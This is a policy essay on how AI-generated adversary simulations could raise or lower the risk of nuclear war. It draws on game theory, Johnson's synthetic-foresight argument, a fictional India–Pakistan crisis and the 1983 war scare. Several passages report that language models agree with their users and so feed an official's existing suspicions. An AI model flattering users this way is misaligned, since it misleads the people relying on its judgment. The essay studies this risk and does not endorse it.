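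Forecasts can still be dangerous when forces are secure. Suppose F is 90 and, hours after reading the simulation's results, the leader receives a warning of incoming missiles. If the leader had previously estimated the probability of an attack at 0.2, the warning would have to be more than 36 times as probable in a real attack as in a false alarm for striking to look better. If the simulation had raised that estimate to 0.5, the warning would have to be only more than nine times as probable. The simulation's results would not have justified a strike when the leader read them, but they would have reduced the evidence needed to justify one later.

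F is also partly an estimate of intent, because setting it at 90 assumes that the rival would choose to retaliate. Suppose the simulated president surrenders after a limited strike in 60 percent of runs, and the leader takes this as the real probability of surrender. If an unanswered strike causes no loss, the expected loss from striking falls from 90 to 36, and an estimate of 0.5 is now well above the threshold. For a state facing secure forces, simulating how the rival would respond to a strike could be more dangerous than simulating whether the rival is about to attack.

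### The option of conceding

Leaders in a crisis can usually do something other than strike or wait. Suppose the state could end the danger by making a concession, such as withdrawing missiles from an ally's territory, at a loss of 20. The leader with F = 30 now waits while the estimate is below 0.2 and concedes once it is higher. This leader never strikes, because the loss from conceding is always smaller than the loss from striking. The simulation that raised the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 would now lead to a concession. If the simulation was wrong, the state would lose 20 unnecessarily but would not have started a nuclear war. A simulation could fail to show this option if the models playing the leaders did not concede, as happened in Payne's games.

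Conceding is this attractive only if the leader expects the rival to stop there. If the leader thinks the rival would still attack with probability q after the concession, conceding has an expected loss of 20 + 100q, which is more than 30 once q exceeds 0.1. The leader with F = 90 would prefer conceding to striking until q reached 0.7. So a simulation that portrays the rival as impossible to satisfy could lead to a strike even if it doesn't change the leader's estimate of the probability of an immediate attack.

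The political scientist Robert Powell proved a stronger result about games between states. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) studies games that are completely stable although striking first has an advantage. Powell identified four general conditions that together guarantee stability. In any game that meets them, the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero, according to the summary of a chapter in his later book, *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009, online edition). A first-strike advantage alone is therefore not enough to cause a war. Real crises can still be dangerous, because they may not meet all four conditions. Powell concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are one factor among several.

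Powell also considered crises with more than two nuclear powers. With M powers, a crisis is still completely stable if leaders would need to think war more than (M − 1)/M likely before a first strike was justified. If F/S is read as the likelihood of war needed to justify a strike, a value of 0.9 guarantees stability among three powers because it exceeds two-thirds, but 0.3 does not. Such results depend on the details of the game, however. Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, solved two elaborated versions of an escalation model and found that the solution could change from restraint to pre-emption depending on the game's structure and the values assigned to the outcomes.

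### Fearful rivals and aggressive rivals

Overestimating the chance of attack is dangerous, but so is underestimating it, as the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1976 in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. He contrasted two models of conflict. In the spiral model, both sides want only to be safe. One puts its forces on alert as a precaution, the other sees preparations for an attack and responds in kind, and each response seems to confirm the original fear. Threats make this worse, and reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so concessions invite further demands and firmness prevents war.

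*Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), describes the dilemma of a government deciding whether to mobilise. Holding back may break a spiral of escalation if the opponent also wants only security, but it may lead to military disaster if the opponent is determined to attack. Developers therefore can't make an adversary simulation safe simply by making the simulated leader less aggressive. That would make the simulation less likely to overstate the adversary's hostility but more likely to understate it, and a leader relying on the result might reassure a government that intended to attack.

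It can be hard to tell the two kinds of rival apart even with decades of hindsight, and an analyst in a crisis has only days to do it. Scholars often cite the First World War as a war that began because each power feared letting the other strike first. But the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had aimed to expand its territory and commerce. Baliga and Sjöström note that the long debate that followed shows how difficult it is to discern a government's true motives.

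### How a few hostile leaders can unravel restraint

Schelling's calculating players avoided the spiral because each knew how likely the other was to attack without good reason. Baliga and Sjöström drop that assumption. In their model, each leader loses something by attacking, and the rival can't observe how much. Some leaders lose so little that they would attack even a peaceful rival. The rest are security-seekers, who want peace but would rather strike first than let the rival do so.

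In an example with invented numbers, two states each hold half of a territory worth 100. War costs each of them 30. A state that attacks a waiting rival has a 90 percent chance of taking everything, and if both attack, each has a 50 percent chance. Each leader also has a private cost of attacking, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 39. Attacking a waiting rival yields an average of 60 (90 − 30) minus the private cost. This beats the 50 from peace only if the private cost is below 10, which is true for about 6 percent of leaders.

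But every other leader has to take that 6 percent into account. If the rival attacks with probability q, any leader whose private cost is below 10 + 30q does better by attacking. At 6 percent, leaders with costs up to about 12 also attack, which raises the share of attackers to 13 percent. That rise frightens leaders with slightly higher costs into attacking, and the share grows to 19 percent, then 25. After 22 steps, every leader attacks. War is certain, although 94 percent of leaders wanted peace and all of them prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this a Hobbesian trap and show that it can start even when the share of hostile leaders is close to zero.

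The trap arises only if leaders' costs are spread widely enough for each step to bring in more attackers, and if every leader would attack when certain that the rival would. If the costs in the example ran from 8 to 60, some leaders would refuse even then. About 4 percent would attack whatever they expected the rival to do, and the chain would stop at 9 percent. So restraint can survive if both sides believe that some leaders in the other's position would never attack. A simulation that left out such leaders could make the trap look inescapable.

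Security-seekers can sometimes avoid conflict in other ways. If a state cannot attack without mobilising, declining to mobilise is a credible signal of peaceful intent, and when hostile leaders are rare enough, the most reluctant leaders will risk staying unmobilised. Talk can help too, even though leaders can lie without penalty. In one solution of the model, both the most peaceful and the most hostile leaders send a friendly message. Tough messages come from security-seekers who would lose fairly little by attacking and want to find out what the other side will do so that they can match it. A simulation that treated harsh language as a sign of aggression would mistake these security-seekers for aggressors and the most hostile leaders for peaceful ones.

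### Why rivals conceal their intentions

If war hurts both sides, they should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational governments sometimes fail to do so. Part of his answer is that each government has private information about its own strength and willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it. A government that is reluctant to fight will get a better deal if its rival thinks it is eager, so the rival has little reason to believe a government that says it is eager.

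Baliga and Sjöström present a version of Fearon's argument in which one state makes a final offer. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and each would have an even chance of winning a war. Whoever won, A would lose 10 by fighting. B would lose 10 if it is tough and 30 if it is reluctant, and A doesn't know which it faces. Both kinds of B would accept an offer of 40, leaving A with 60. If A offered 20, a reluctant B would accept and A would keep 80, but a tough B would fight and A could expect 40 from the war. The lower offer is better for A if it thinks B is more likely than not to be reluctant. A may therefore choose to risk war even though its reasoning is sound.

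The same incentives affect the speeches that go into a simulation. A president who suspects that a rival's staff is using his public threats to simulate him has one more reason to make them. Military posture can mislead in a similar way. In the models in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First* (Wagner 1991), forces aimed at the enemy's weapons serve to convince the adversary that a state might attack as a last resort, though they do not allow it to attack with confidence. A simulation could easily misrepresent this bargaining tactic as a plan to attack.

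### When better estimates make war less likely

A more accurate simulation clearly helps when leaders are too frightened. If F is 30 and a leader mistakenly estimates 0.5, a simulation that lowers the estimate to 0.2 removes the reason to strike. The benefit is greatest when striking first offers a large advantage, which is also when an error would do the most harm.

Better estimates can also prevent a crisis from starting. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) treats nuclear crises as contests in which each side raises the risk that events will get out of control until one side backs down. It defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike the state would run to prevail. Suppose one state would accept a 30 percent risk and the other 10 percent. If both know which is more resolute, the less resolute state never escalates,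 because it would only have to back down later, at greater risk. Crises occur when the balance of resolve is uncertain and each side may think the other will back down first. A simulation could therefore help if it ranked the two sides correctly and both governments accepted the ranking, even if its estimates of their resolve were inexact. If each government ran its own simulation and concluded that the other would back down, the simulations would make a crisis more likely.

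Information that is better but still incomplete can increase the risk of war. In the earlier dispute over territory, suppose A knows there is a 40 percent chance that B is reluctant to fight. Without a simulation, A offers 40 and there is no war. With one, A correctly learns in half of all cases that B is tough. In the other half, the simulation raises the chance that B is reluctant to 80 percent, and that figure is perfectly calibrated. A now makes the lower offer in this second half of cases, and one in five of those offers leads to war, so the overall chance of war rises from zero to 10 percent. A still has good reason to use the simulation, because its expected gain rises from 60 to 66. A perfect simulation would bring the chance of war back to zero, because A would always know which offer B would accept. An imperfect one could pass every test of calibration and still encourage its users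 to take more risks.

Accurate estimates don't prevent war when the rival is about to attack. If F is 30, a correct estimate of 0.9 for the chance of attack favours a first strike unless a concession or another way out remains. Accurate estimates may not help much with fears about the future either. Baliga and Sjöström discuss cases in which one state is growing stronger and can't commit to keeping a peace agreement later. War may then be unavoidable even if neither side has private information. A simulation might correctly show that today's president wants peace, but the declining state worries about what a stronger rival will want in ten years.

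### What the rival believes about the estimate

A leader's estimate can be accurate and still fail to prevent war, because the rival acts on what it thinks the leader believes. Suppose each of two states will strike if it puts the chance of being attacked above 0.3. The first state's staff runs a simulation, correctly concludes that the rival doesn't want war, and puts the chance of attack at 0.2, so its leader decides to wait. The rival knows about the simulation, but the result is secret, and it guesses that the figure was 0.5. It therefore expects a first strike, raises its own estimate above 0.3, and attacks.

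*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, distinguishes several sources of such conflicts. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do. Misperception is imperfect observation of what it has done. Misunderstanding concerns beliefs about beliefs, as in the example above. Developers of adversary simulations mostly hope to reduce mistrust and misperception, but an opponent who learns of a secret simulation may have more ways to misjudge what its users believe.

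It also matters whether both sides know that a mistake has occurred. In the published chapter, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) contrast public misperceptions, which lead to eventual cooperation, with private ones, which lead to conflict. In their earlier model, *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), spirals that begin with a misperception can end. After enough time, people conclude that the conflict probably started by mistake and so is weak evidence about the other side's character, and they try cooperating again. But this learning happens over successive generations in the model, while a nuclear crisis may last less than two weeks.

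Publishing the simulation's result would not solve the problem. A government planning an attack would also want to announce a reassuring result, so its rival would have little reason to trust the announcement. Schelling's discussion of surprise attack suggests a better method, which is to let the rival see for itself that the bombers are on the ground, so that it doesn't have to take anyone's word for it. He argued that keeping an enemy from wrongly suspecting an attack can matter more than keeping military secrets, and he praised President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for recognising this.

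### Leaders who do not calculate calmly

These models assume that people know what they want, assign probabilities and compare expected losses. Baliga and Sjöström state that their survey treats each state as a single actor and leaves out misperception and bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to work out the best choice. F and S also have no agreed values. Two advisers with the same forecast could reach different thresholds if one counts only immediate deaths and the other includes the collapse of government and food supplies.

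McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, considers the assumption of rationality dubious at best. She argues that overconfident people neglect base rates and that people under time pressure tend to let feelings override facts. She is most concerned about rulers with few institutional constraints, whose advisers owe their positions to loyalty and may be afraid to disagree. Such a ruler might react strongly when the estimated probability of an attack rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even if the better choice stays the same. Schelling's nervous homeowner has no threshold for shooting, and every increase in fear makes him more likely to shoot.

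Strategists tried to represent such differences between leaders long before language models. Davis (1989) did so for RAND with simulated decision-makers in *Studying first-strike stability with knowledge-based models of human decisionmaking*. Designers can give a simulated leader fears and fixed ideas that are hard to fit into an equation, but they then have to decide how those fears affect its choices.

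Leaders may also show more restraint than expected from the arithmetic, as Kennedy did when he chose not to retaliate after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba. If a president refuses to start a nuclear war over a merely probable attack, however high the probability, a simulation that raises his estimate of that probability will not lead him to strike.

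## The case that simulations make nuclear crises more dangerous

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, expects generative AI to give leaders more persuasive scenarios than they can assess. Many would include an adversary's supposed reasoning and a percentage probability. He calls this output synthetic foresight. Most theories of crisis stability instead attribute leaders' mistakes to knowing too little about each other. Johnson's peer-reviewed article, *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (European Journal of International Security, 2026), describes three ways synthetic foresight could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. It could make unlikely escalation seem normal, label ambiguous acts as hostile, and lead governments to bring about the crisis they were trying to predict.

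However, intelligence services had too much material long before AI. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, studied how Japan surprised the United States in 1941 even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarises her explanation that analysts missed the signals amid the noise. According to Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, Stalin also had abundant warning of the German invasion that year but believed he could avert it by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. Johnson therefore overstates the contrast between past scarcity and present abundance. But simulations do change the kind of material analysts receive. Better analysts might have picked out the important Japanese messages in the American files of 1941, whereas a file of 500 simulated crises contains no messages from the adversary.

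### How exploration turns into advice

All three dangers arise because generative AI blurs the distinction between foresight and forecasting. Johnson argues that it also turns forecasts into advice. Suppose staff ask an AI system how a blockade might develop. The system returns 20 scenarios, ranks them by probability, animates the top one on a map and recommends a response. The staff wanted to know what was possible, but the ranking encourages them to plan for the top scenario. Once the recommended response is in an options paper, officials will argue about whether to carry it out and may never ask whether the scenario behind it was realistic.

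Johnson gives several reasons why officials might not question a simulation. Vivid displays can make them feel afraid and short of time, which narrows their attention. Language models tend to agree with their users, so an official who already suspects an attack will probably get more reasons to suspect one. People may also trust a system that talks like a person as if it were one. Officials may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, which researchers have observed in aviation and medicine. These concerns are reasonable, but the research behind them did not involve heads of government in a nuclear crisis.

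### Repetition and the normalisation of nuclear war

Johnson's first mechanism works slowly. A model keeps generating crises that end in nuclear use, and the planners who read them get used to that ending and write a contingency plan for it. The military then rehearses the plan in exercises, funds it, and teaches it to new officers as doctrine. By then, hardly anyone remembers that software produced the scenario as one of many possibilities.

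Predictions of unlikely disasters usually turn out wrong, and Johnson notes that this has made intelligence officials reluctant to offer them. A model can simulate a Chinese nuclear strike a hundred times in a day, and the officer who forwards the results can protect their own reputation by saying that the results came from the system. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), a commentary that takes up Johnson's idea, suggests that if a pre-emptive strike comes out as the best choice in six of ten simulations, planners will use that number when they assess real threats. It cites no case in which planners did so.

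Psychologists have tested part of this mechanism, though with much more ordinary events. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine future encounters that combined people, places and objects from their own lives. On the main day of testing, the students imagined half of the events once and half four times, then rated how plausible each was on a five-point scale. Unpleasant events averaged 2.27 when imagined once and 2.77 when imagined four times, while neutral events showed no reliable change. Unpleasant events imagined once seemed less plausible than neutral ones. With repetition they came to seem about as plausible, though still not especially likely. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* describes another small experiment, in which people rated the plausibility of events they had imagined many times at 2.93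 and that of other events at 2.60.

A later pair of experiments found the effect only for events that people were unsure about. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, asked 32 young adults to imagine events that either fitted or clearly didn't fit their plans for the coming month. Imagining the events three times did not change how strongly people believed they would happen. In a second experiment with 69 people, belief did rise for uncertain events. The third time people imagined an event, the odds of a higher belief rating were 75 percent greater than the first time.

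If this carries over to nuclear strategy, which nobody has shown, repetition would have little effect on officials who are confident that a nuclear attack won't happen, and more effect during a crisis, when they no longer know what to expect. That doesn't fit well with Johnson's account of a gradual drift into doctrine, much of which would have to happen in peacetime. But officials mostly read a simulation's results in a briefing rather than imagine the events, so research on repeated statements may be more relevant, and its findings are less reassuring. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues cite work in which repetition made even obviously false claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square, seem slightly less false.

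Making unlikely wars easier to imagine could also help planners. Schelling complained that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes. A contingency they haven't considered looks strange, so they think it improbable and don't prepare for it. A system that made them consider strange contingencies would help. In Johnson's mechanism, planners make the opposite mistake and think something is probable because they have seen it so often.

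Johnson once put more emphasis on the danger of ignoring nuclear war. In *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (2022), he accused most defence planners of denial and complacency about it, and recommended imaginative scenarios as a remedy for overconfidence. The two articles are compatible if the benefit comes from building the scenario. He wanted scenario writers to specify a cause, trace how it leads to the outcome, justify the theory that connects them and say what evidence would count against it. A planner who receives 200 finished scenarios has done none of this. But a staff could require its planners to do that work on the model's output, and the danger would then depend largely on how carefully people use the system.

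### Hostile labels for ambiguous acts

Johnson's second mechanism can take effect within hours. One side does something ambiguous, such as moving fuel at night. The other side's system matches the movement to patterns from earlier crises and labels it, perhaps as "escalatory", with a level of confidence. A human analyst might have listed two or three innocent explanations, but the system shows only one answer. Officials then interpret later events in light of that label. Because it looks like a measurement, an adviser who urges patience seems to be contradicting the evidence.

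Johnson's example is Iran's 2025 attack on an American base in Qatar. Iran was retaliating for American strikes and designed the attack to avoid casualties, which human analysts recognised as a sign of restraint. Johnson suggests that a generative AI system might have classed the attack simply as aggression. He doesn't report testing one, and a current model may not miss the signal, since the models in Payne's crisis games reasoned at length about what their opponents were thinking. Trouble is more likely to come from how a system displays its assessment. If it has to label every act "escalatory" or "not escalatory", neither label fits a retaliation meant to end the exchange, even if the model has identified its purpose correctly.

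### A fictional crisis between India and Pakistan

Johnson uses a short story to show how such a label might affect a government. The story is set in 2029, when the Indian public is demanding a response to a bombing in Kashmir. An Indian AI system called Trinetra combines satellite images, intercepted communications, rail-freight records and social media, and gives a 74 percent chance that Pakistan is preparing "nuclear signalling" within 72 hours. It classifies Pakistan's intent as escalatory, with high confidence, because of fuel convoys at night and road closures near missile brigades.

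A senior analyst objects that the convoys are moving on the dates of Pakistan's annual exercise. Nobody has seen warheads joined to missiles or short-range missiles leaving for the field. Pakistani command traffic is routine, the hotlines still work, and private contacts suggest that Islamabad wants to calm things down. The defence minister asks what will happen if she is wrong. Meanwhile, Trinetra shows animations of missile launchers spreading out, and under time pressure the officials start to treat the animations as proof. The government orders a quiet, partial dispersal of its forces and strengthens its air defences.

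Pakistan's own system, Shaheen, then reports an 81 percent chance that India is preparing to destroy Pakistan's leadership in a surprise attack. Pakistan announces a "readiness check", moves a missile battery and closes two bases. Trinetra classifies these steps as confirmation, and its confidence level rises. The analyst objects again, and the prime minister orders the alert to proceed. The story ends before anyone uses a nuclear weapon.

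The story is an illustration, not evidence that governments would behave this way. Johnson wrote his scenarios with the help of language models, including ChatGPT, partly to examine how such models portray nuclear crises. He acknowledges the criticism that scenarios written by language models favour escalation and make events look inevitable, so some of the story's steady escalation may come from the tools he used. At one point, the analyst in the story makes Johnson's argument about the Iranian attack on the base in Qatar.

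Still, the story contains a recognisable error. Trinetra's estimate apparently leaves out the exercise calendar, which the analyst took into account. Suppose that after a bombing like this, there is a 20 percent chance that Pakistan will prepare a nuclear signal. If it is preparing one, the convoys and road closures have a 90 percent chance of appearing. If it isn't, they have an 80 percent chance, because the annual exercise is due anyway. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, so seeing the convoys and closures should raise the estimate from 20 to 22 percent. To raise it to 74 percent, they would have to be about 11 times as likely when Pakistan was preparing a signal as when it wasn't.

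The officials make a separate mistake by treating a 74 percent chance of nuclear signalling as a 74 percent chance of an attack. Nuclear signalling means using nuclear forces to send a message, for instance by moving missiles where the other side will see them. The Indian government responds by dispersing forces in a way that Pakistan takes for preparations to strike, and it doesn't use its working hotlines to ask about the convoys. These mistakes don't depend on AI, and neither does the minister's question, "And if you're wrong?" Cautious officials have always asked it, and it favours whichever adviser predicts the worst.

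### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

The second half of the story introduces Johnson's third mechanism, the synthetic feedback loop. A government acts on a simulated threat, its rival sees the preparations and responds, and the first government's system interprets the response as proof that the threat was real. In a companion story about Taiwan, an American and a Chinese system drive up each other's estimates in the same way.

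This is the spiral model that Jervis described in 1976, with software doing some of the interpretation. India's dispersal has alarmed Pakistan, and a frightened Pakistan would alert its forces whether or not it had ever planned to threaten India. The alert is therefore weak evidence of Pakistan's original intent. If Trinetra doesn't account for India's own moves, it could make the spiral worse, because it will count the alert as independent support for its first warning even though that warning helped cause the alert.

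The loop continues only if each side detects the other's precautions, misreads them and responds with precautions of its own. Johnson adds that leaders under pressure tend to prefer action to waiting, which would help keep the loop going. He also describes a slower version, in which simulated threats enter contingency plans, the plans change how forces are deployed, and the rival adjusts its forces to match.

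### The Soviet computer of the early 1980s

Most of this could happen without generative AI, and some of it may already have happened. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union ran Operation RYaN, an intelligence effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the West. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published a secret 1990 report on it by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Soviet specialists had apparently built a computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including indicators reported by agents abroad. The model produced alarming results, calculating that by 1984 Soviet power had declined to 45 percent of that of the United States.

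In November 1983 NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union grounded almost all flights except reconnaissance and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, saw signs of an unusual Soviet alert and chose not to raise the Western alert level. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he had acted on instinct and without guidance about what the Soviet alert might mean.

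How close the two sides came to war is still in dispute. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, but six years later the board concluded that they had been genuinely worried. It is also unclear how much anyone in Moscow relied on the computer, and the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service doubted that Soviet computing projects would deliver as promised. Soviet leaders' fear also predated the computer. A 1988 CIA assessment attributed RYaN partly to concern among top Soviet leaders, so the software may mostly have quantified fears they already had.

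The episode weakens Johnson's claim that synthetic foresight is a distinct force, because ordinary worst-case planning can also make an attack seem normal, make an exercise look like a threat and set off a spiral of alerts. But generative AI does change some conditions. RYaN needed teams of specialists and a network of agents, while a single officer can now produce a simulated attack plan in minutes. The Soviet model compared the two sides' power, whereas a language model can write out an American president's supposed reasons for attacking, and keep supplying more for as long as a worried official asks. Human planners can invent such reasons too, but colleagues who know their leanings can allow for them. These differences in scale and authorship could matter a good deal even if the underlying mechanisms are old.

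### How much of the argument has support

The steps in Johnson's argument vary widely in how much evidence supports them.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Governments in a crisis can misread each other's actions | Established by history, including the U-2 incident of 1962 |
| Language models can produce fluent escalation scenarios, and the share of runs that end in war is not a real-world probability | Established by tests and by how the simulations work |
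| Repetition makes uncertain events seem more plausible | Borrowed from small experiments on everyday events |
| People defer to machines, and models agree with their users | Borrowed from aviation, medicine and ordinary use of AI |
| Planners turn simulated scenarios into doctrine | Conjecture |
| Leaders follow a simulation against better-informed advisers | Conjecture, illustrated by fiction |
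| The overall risk of nuclear war rises | Conjecture |

Other specialists share some of the concern. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) also warns that decision-support systems bring new forms of bias into nuclear decisions. But we can't tell from this warning how large the effect would be.

All three mechanisms become much weaker if officials don't defer to what the system produces. Johnson acknowledges that they may not, citing a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, in which leaders delayed their decisions to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. He treats this delay as another danger because commanders need to act quickly. But in a nuclear crisis that lasts for days, delay may give diplomats time to find a way out. If both deference and hesitation count as harm, it is hard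 to say what behaviour would count against the theory. A more testable version would predict that officials who see simulations raise alert levels sooner than officials who have the same intelligence without them. Johnson does propose testing his mechanisms in wargames with human and AI players.

He also concedes that the effects are "not deterministic". He writes that, under the right conditions, AI could support restraint by filtering out false alarms and giving leaders more time. He gives an example that is nearly the reverse of his Trinetra story. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic tools reportedly helped to clarify activity at Pakistani bases, which made it less likely that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

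A simulation's effect may depend as much on the leader as on the software. In an August follow-up, *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, Johnson (2026) uses the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between hedgehogs, who hold to one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many and revise their views. He expects the two types to differ in when they trust, question or override machine advice. The same 74 percent warning could therefore be harmless in one government and dangerous in another.

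Johnson doubts that more accurate or more transparent models would be enough, because the problem lies partly in how people think. He recommends training officials to recognise their own biases and borrowing routines from medicine and aviation that make people slow down, such as the "diagnostic timeout", in which doctors stop to check their reasoning. The officials in his Indian crisis room could have used such a timeout to check the dates of Pakistan's exercise and call Islamabad.

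## The case that simulations help leaders understand an adversary and avoid war

In Johnson's story, the Indian system treats Pakistan's missile movements as confirmation of hostile intent, although India's own dispersal probably provoked them. The political scientists Marcus Holmes of William & Mary and Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham think AI could help leaders avoid this kind of mistake. They argue this in *The role of artificial intelligence in nuclear crisis decision making*, a 2024 article in the Australian Journal of International Affairs, and in a brief for Toni Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025).

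### Recognising a frightened rival

Holmes and Wheeler want leaders to exercise what they call security dilemma sensibility. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, as in Jervis's spiral. Leaders show this sensibility when they accept that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own moves may have helped cause that fear.

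An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose leaders think there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is planning to attack. They disperse their missiles, and the rival then puts its forces on alert. A rival planning an attack would do this 90 percent of the time. A rival that only wanted security would do it 70 percent of the time after seeing the dispersal, but only 10 percent of the time if nothing had provoked it. Leaders who take their own dispersal into account should raise their estimate to only 24 percent, while leaders who forget it would raise theirs to 69 percent.

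According to Holmes and Wheeler, AI might help because it can search large amounts of historical and current data for patterns that analysts overlook. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a summary of their article, adds that AI offers an unemotional perspective and can help decipher multiple motives. An adviser who has spent a week warning of an attack may find it hard to write a convincing account of why the rival might be afraid. A language model can write that account in a minute, then write another in which the rival is aggressive. But the model can only take the dispersal into account if the staff includes its own government's moves in the documents.

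Holmes and Wheeler also say that AI can't feel fear or trust, because it has no emotional intelligence and doesn't learn from experience as people do. They worry that leaders who rely on it too much will neglect direct contact with the other side, which is often how trust develops. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and counts interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that require human insight and empathy. That objection is stronger against a system used to infer what a rival wants than against one used to remind leaders that fear might explain the rival's behavior.

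The evidence for their proposal consists of theory and thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, the 1983 NATO exercise. These thought experiments benefit from hindsight, because it is already known which explanation leaders should have considered. Even then, the history may be uncertain. *Able Archer 83 and the Myths of the Second Cold War* (2020) challenges the popular account that the exercise nearly led to nuclear war. If that challenge is right, a system that convinced NATO that Moscow was close to launching its missiles would have been wrong, although the extra caution might have done NATO little harm.

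### Comparing simulations with human advisers

Leaders without a simulation still have to rely on someone's guess about the adversary, so it makes more sense to compare simulations with the advice leaders already get than with perfect knowledge of the adversary's intentions. That advice is often poor. The European Leadership Network warns that mental shortcuts become particularly problematic in crises, when information is incomplete and the stakes are high. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* lists gut feeling, bias and random variation among the influences on nuclear decisions.

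Both sides made such mistakes in 1983. According to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, KGB analysts were trying to confirm that the West was preparing an attack, while American intelligence could not imagine that Moscow took the threat of a first strike seriously. The American error looks like mirror-imaging, the assumption that the other side sees the world as you do. Groupthink, the pressure within a close group to agree, can then keep anyone from pointing out the error.

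American analysts had also misjudged Moscow in September 1962. They concluded in an official estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the first missiles had reached the island days earlier. They thought such a move would break with Soviet practice and be riskier than anything they expected from Khrushchev.

Human advisers can also judge an adversary well. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy doubted that negotiation would get the missiles out of Cuba. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev, thought Khrushchev could accept a settlement that let him claim to have saved Cuba from an invasion. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that in the crises of 1962 and 1983 a human being's judgment was better than the doctrine of the day, though it would be imprudent to count on this happening again. A simulation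 would probably have added little to Thompson's advice. It could be more useful to a government that has no such adviser, or whose advisers are afraid to speak.

The practical question is whether advisers understand an adversary better with a simulation than without one. Even a mediocre simulation could help if its mistakes differed from theirs. But language models learn from many of the same histories and articles that advisers have read, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Advisers may also put less effort into their own analysis once a simulation has produced one.

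### Mapping pathways instead of predicting

Leo Keay, whose simulations of a war over Taiwan were discussed earlier, argues in his RUSI article that AI is valuable for mapping the many ways a crisis could escalate, with the costs and risks of each, and that it shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts. He also considers it risky to refuse to use AI, because strategists have so few real crises to study. A simulated war can expose an assumption that nobody had noticed, although it isn't evidence in the way a real crisis is.

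The number of runs matters more for finding surprising possibilities than for prediction. Suppose a model produces a certain surprising course of events in 1 percent of runs. The chance of seeing it at least once is 4 percent in four runs, about as many scenarios as a planning staff might write by hand, and 95 percent in 300 runs (1 minus 0.99^300). Seeing it can be useful even if its real-world probability isn't 1 percent. However, a course of events that appears in three of 300 runs is easy to overlook, especially if the briefing covers only the most common outcomes.

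Such a tool might have helped in September 1962. If the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba in a few of several hundred simulations, analysts could still have called that outcome unlikely, but they would have had a reason to ask what the preparations would look like from the air. For more than a month before 14 October, no American U-2 flew over western Cuba, where crews were building some of the missile sites.

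Keay expects future systems to divide this work among many specialised models. One might map escalation, another might represent what the adversary perceives, and a third might look for ways to end the war. The third would be a sensible precaution, because a simulation's list of options can easily omit realistic ways to end the war.

### What Keay found, and where the findings came from

Besides the war over Taiwan, Keay has simulated a conflict in 2035 in which the United States, China and Russia fight in several theatres. First nuclear use tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war. Keay reports that nuclear strikes were usually limited and aimed at operational targets, and that escalation often stopped short of all-out war. Decisive victories were rare, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses, or bargaining while both sides suffered severe damage. Keay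 calls this "optimal instability", because the sides have strong incentives to escalate but are also under strong pressure to avoid catastrophe.

These findings could restrain a leader who hoped to win a war with nuclear weapons, because this rarely worked in the simulations. But a leader who had held back for fear that any nuclear strike would destroy both countries might conclude that a small one was an acceptable risk.

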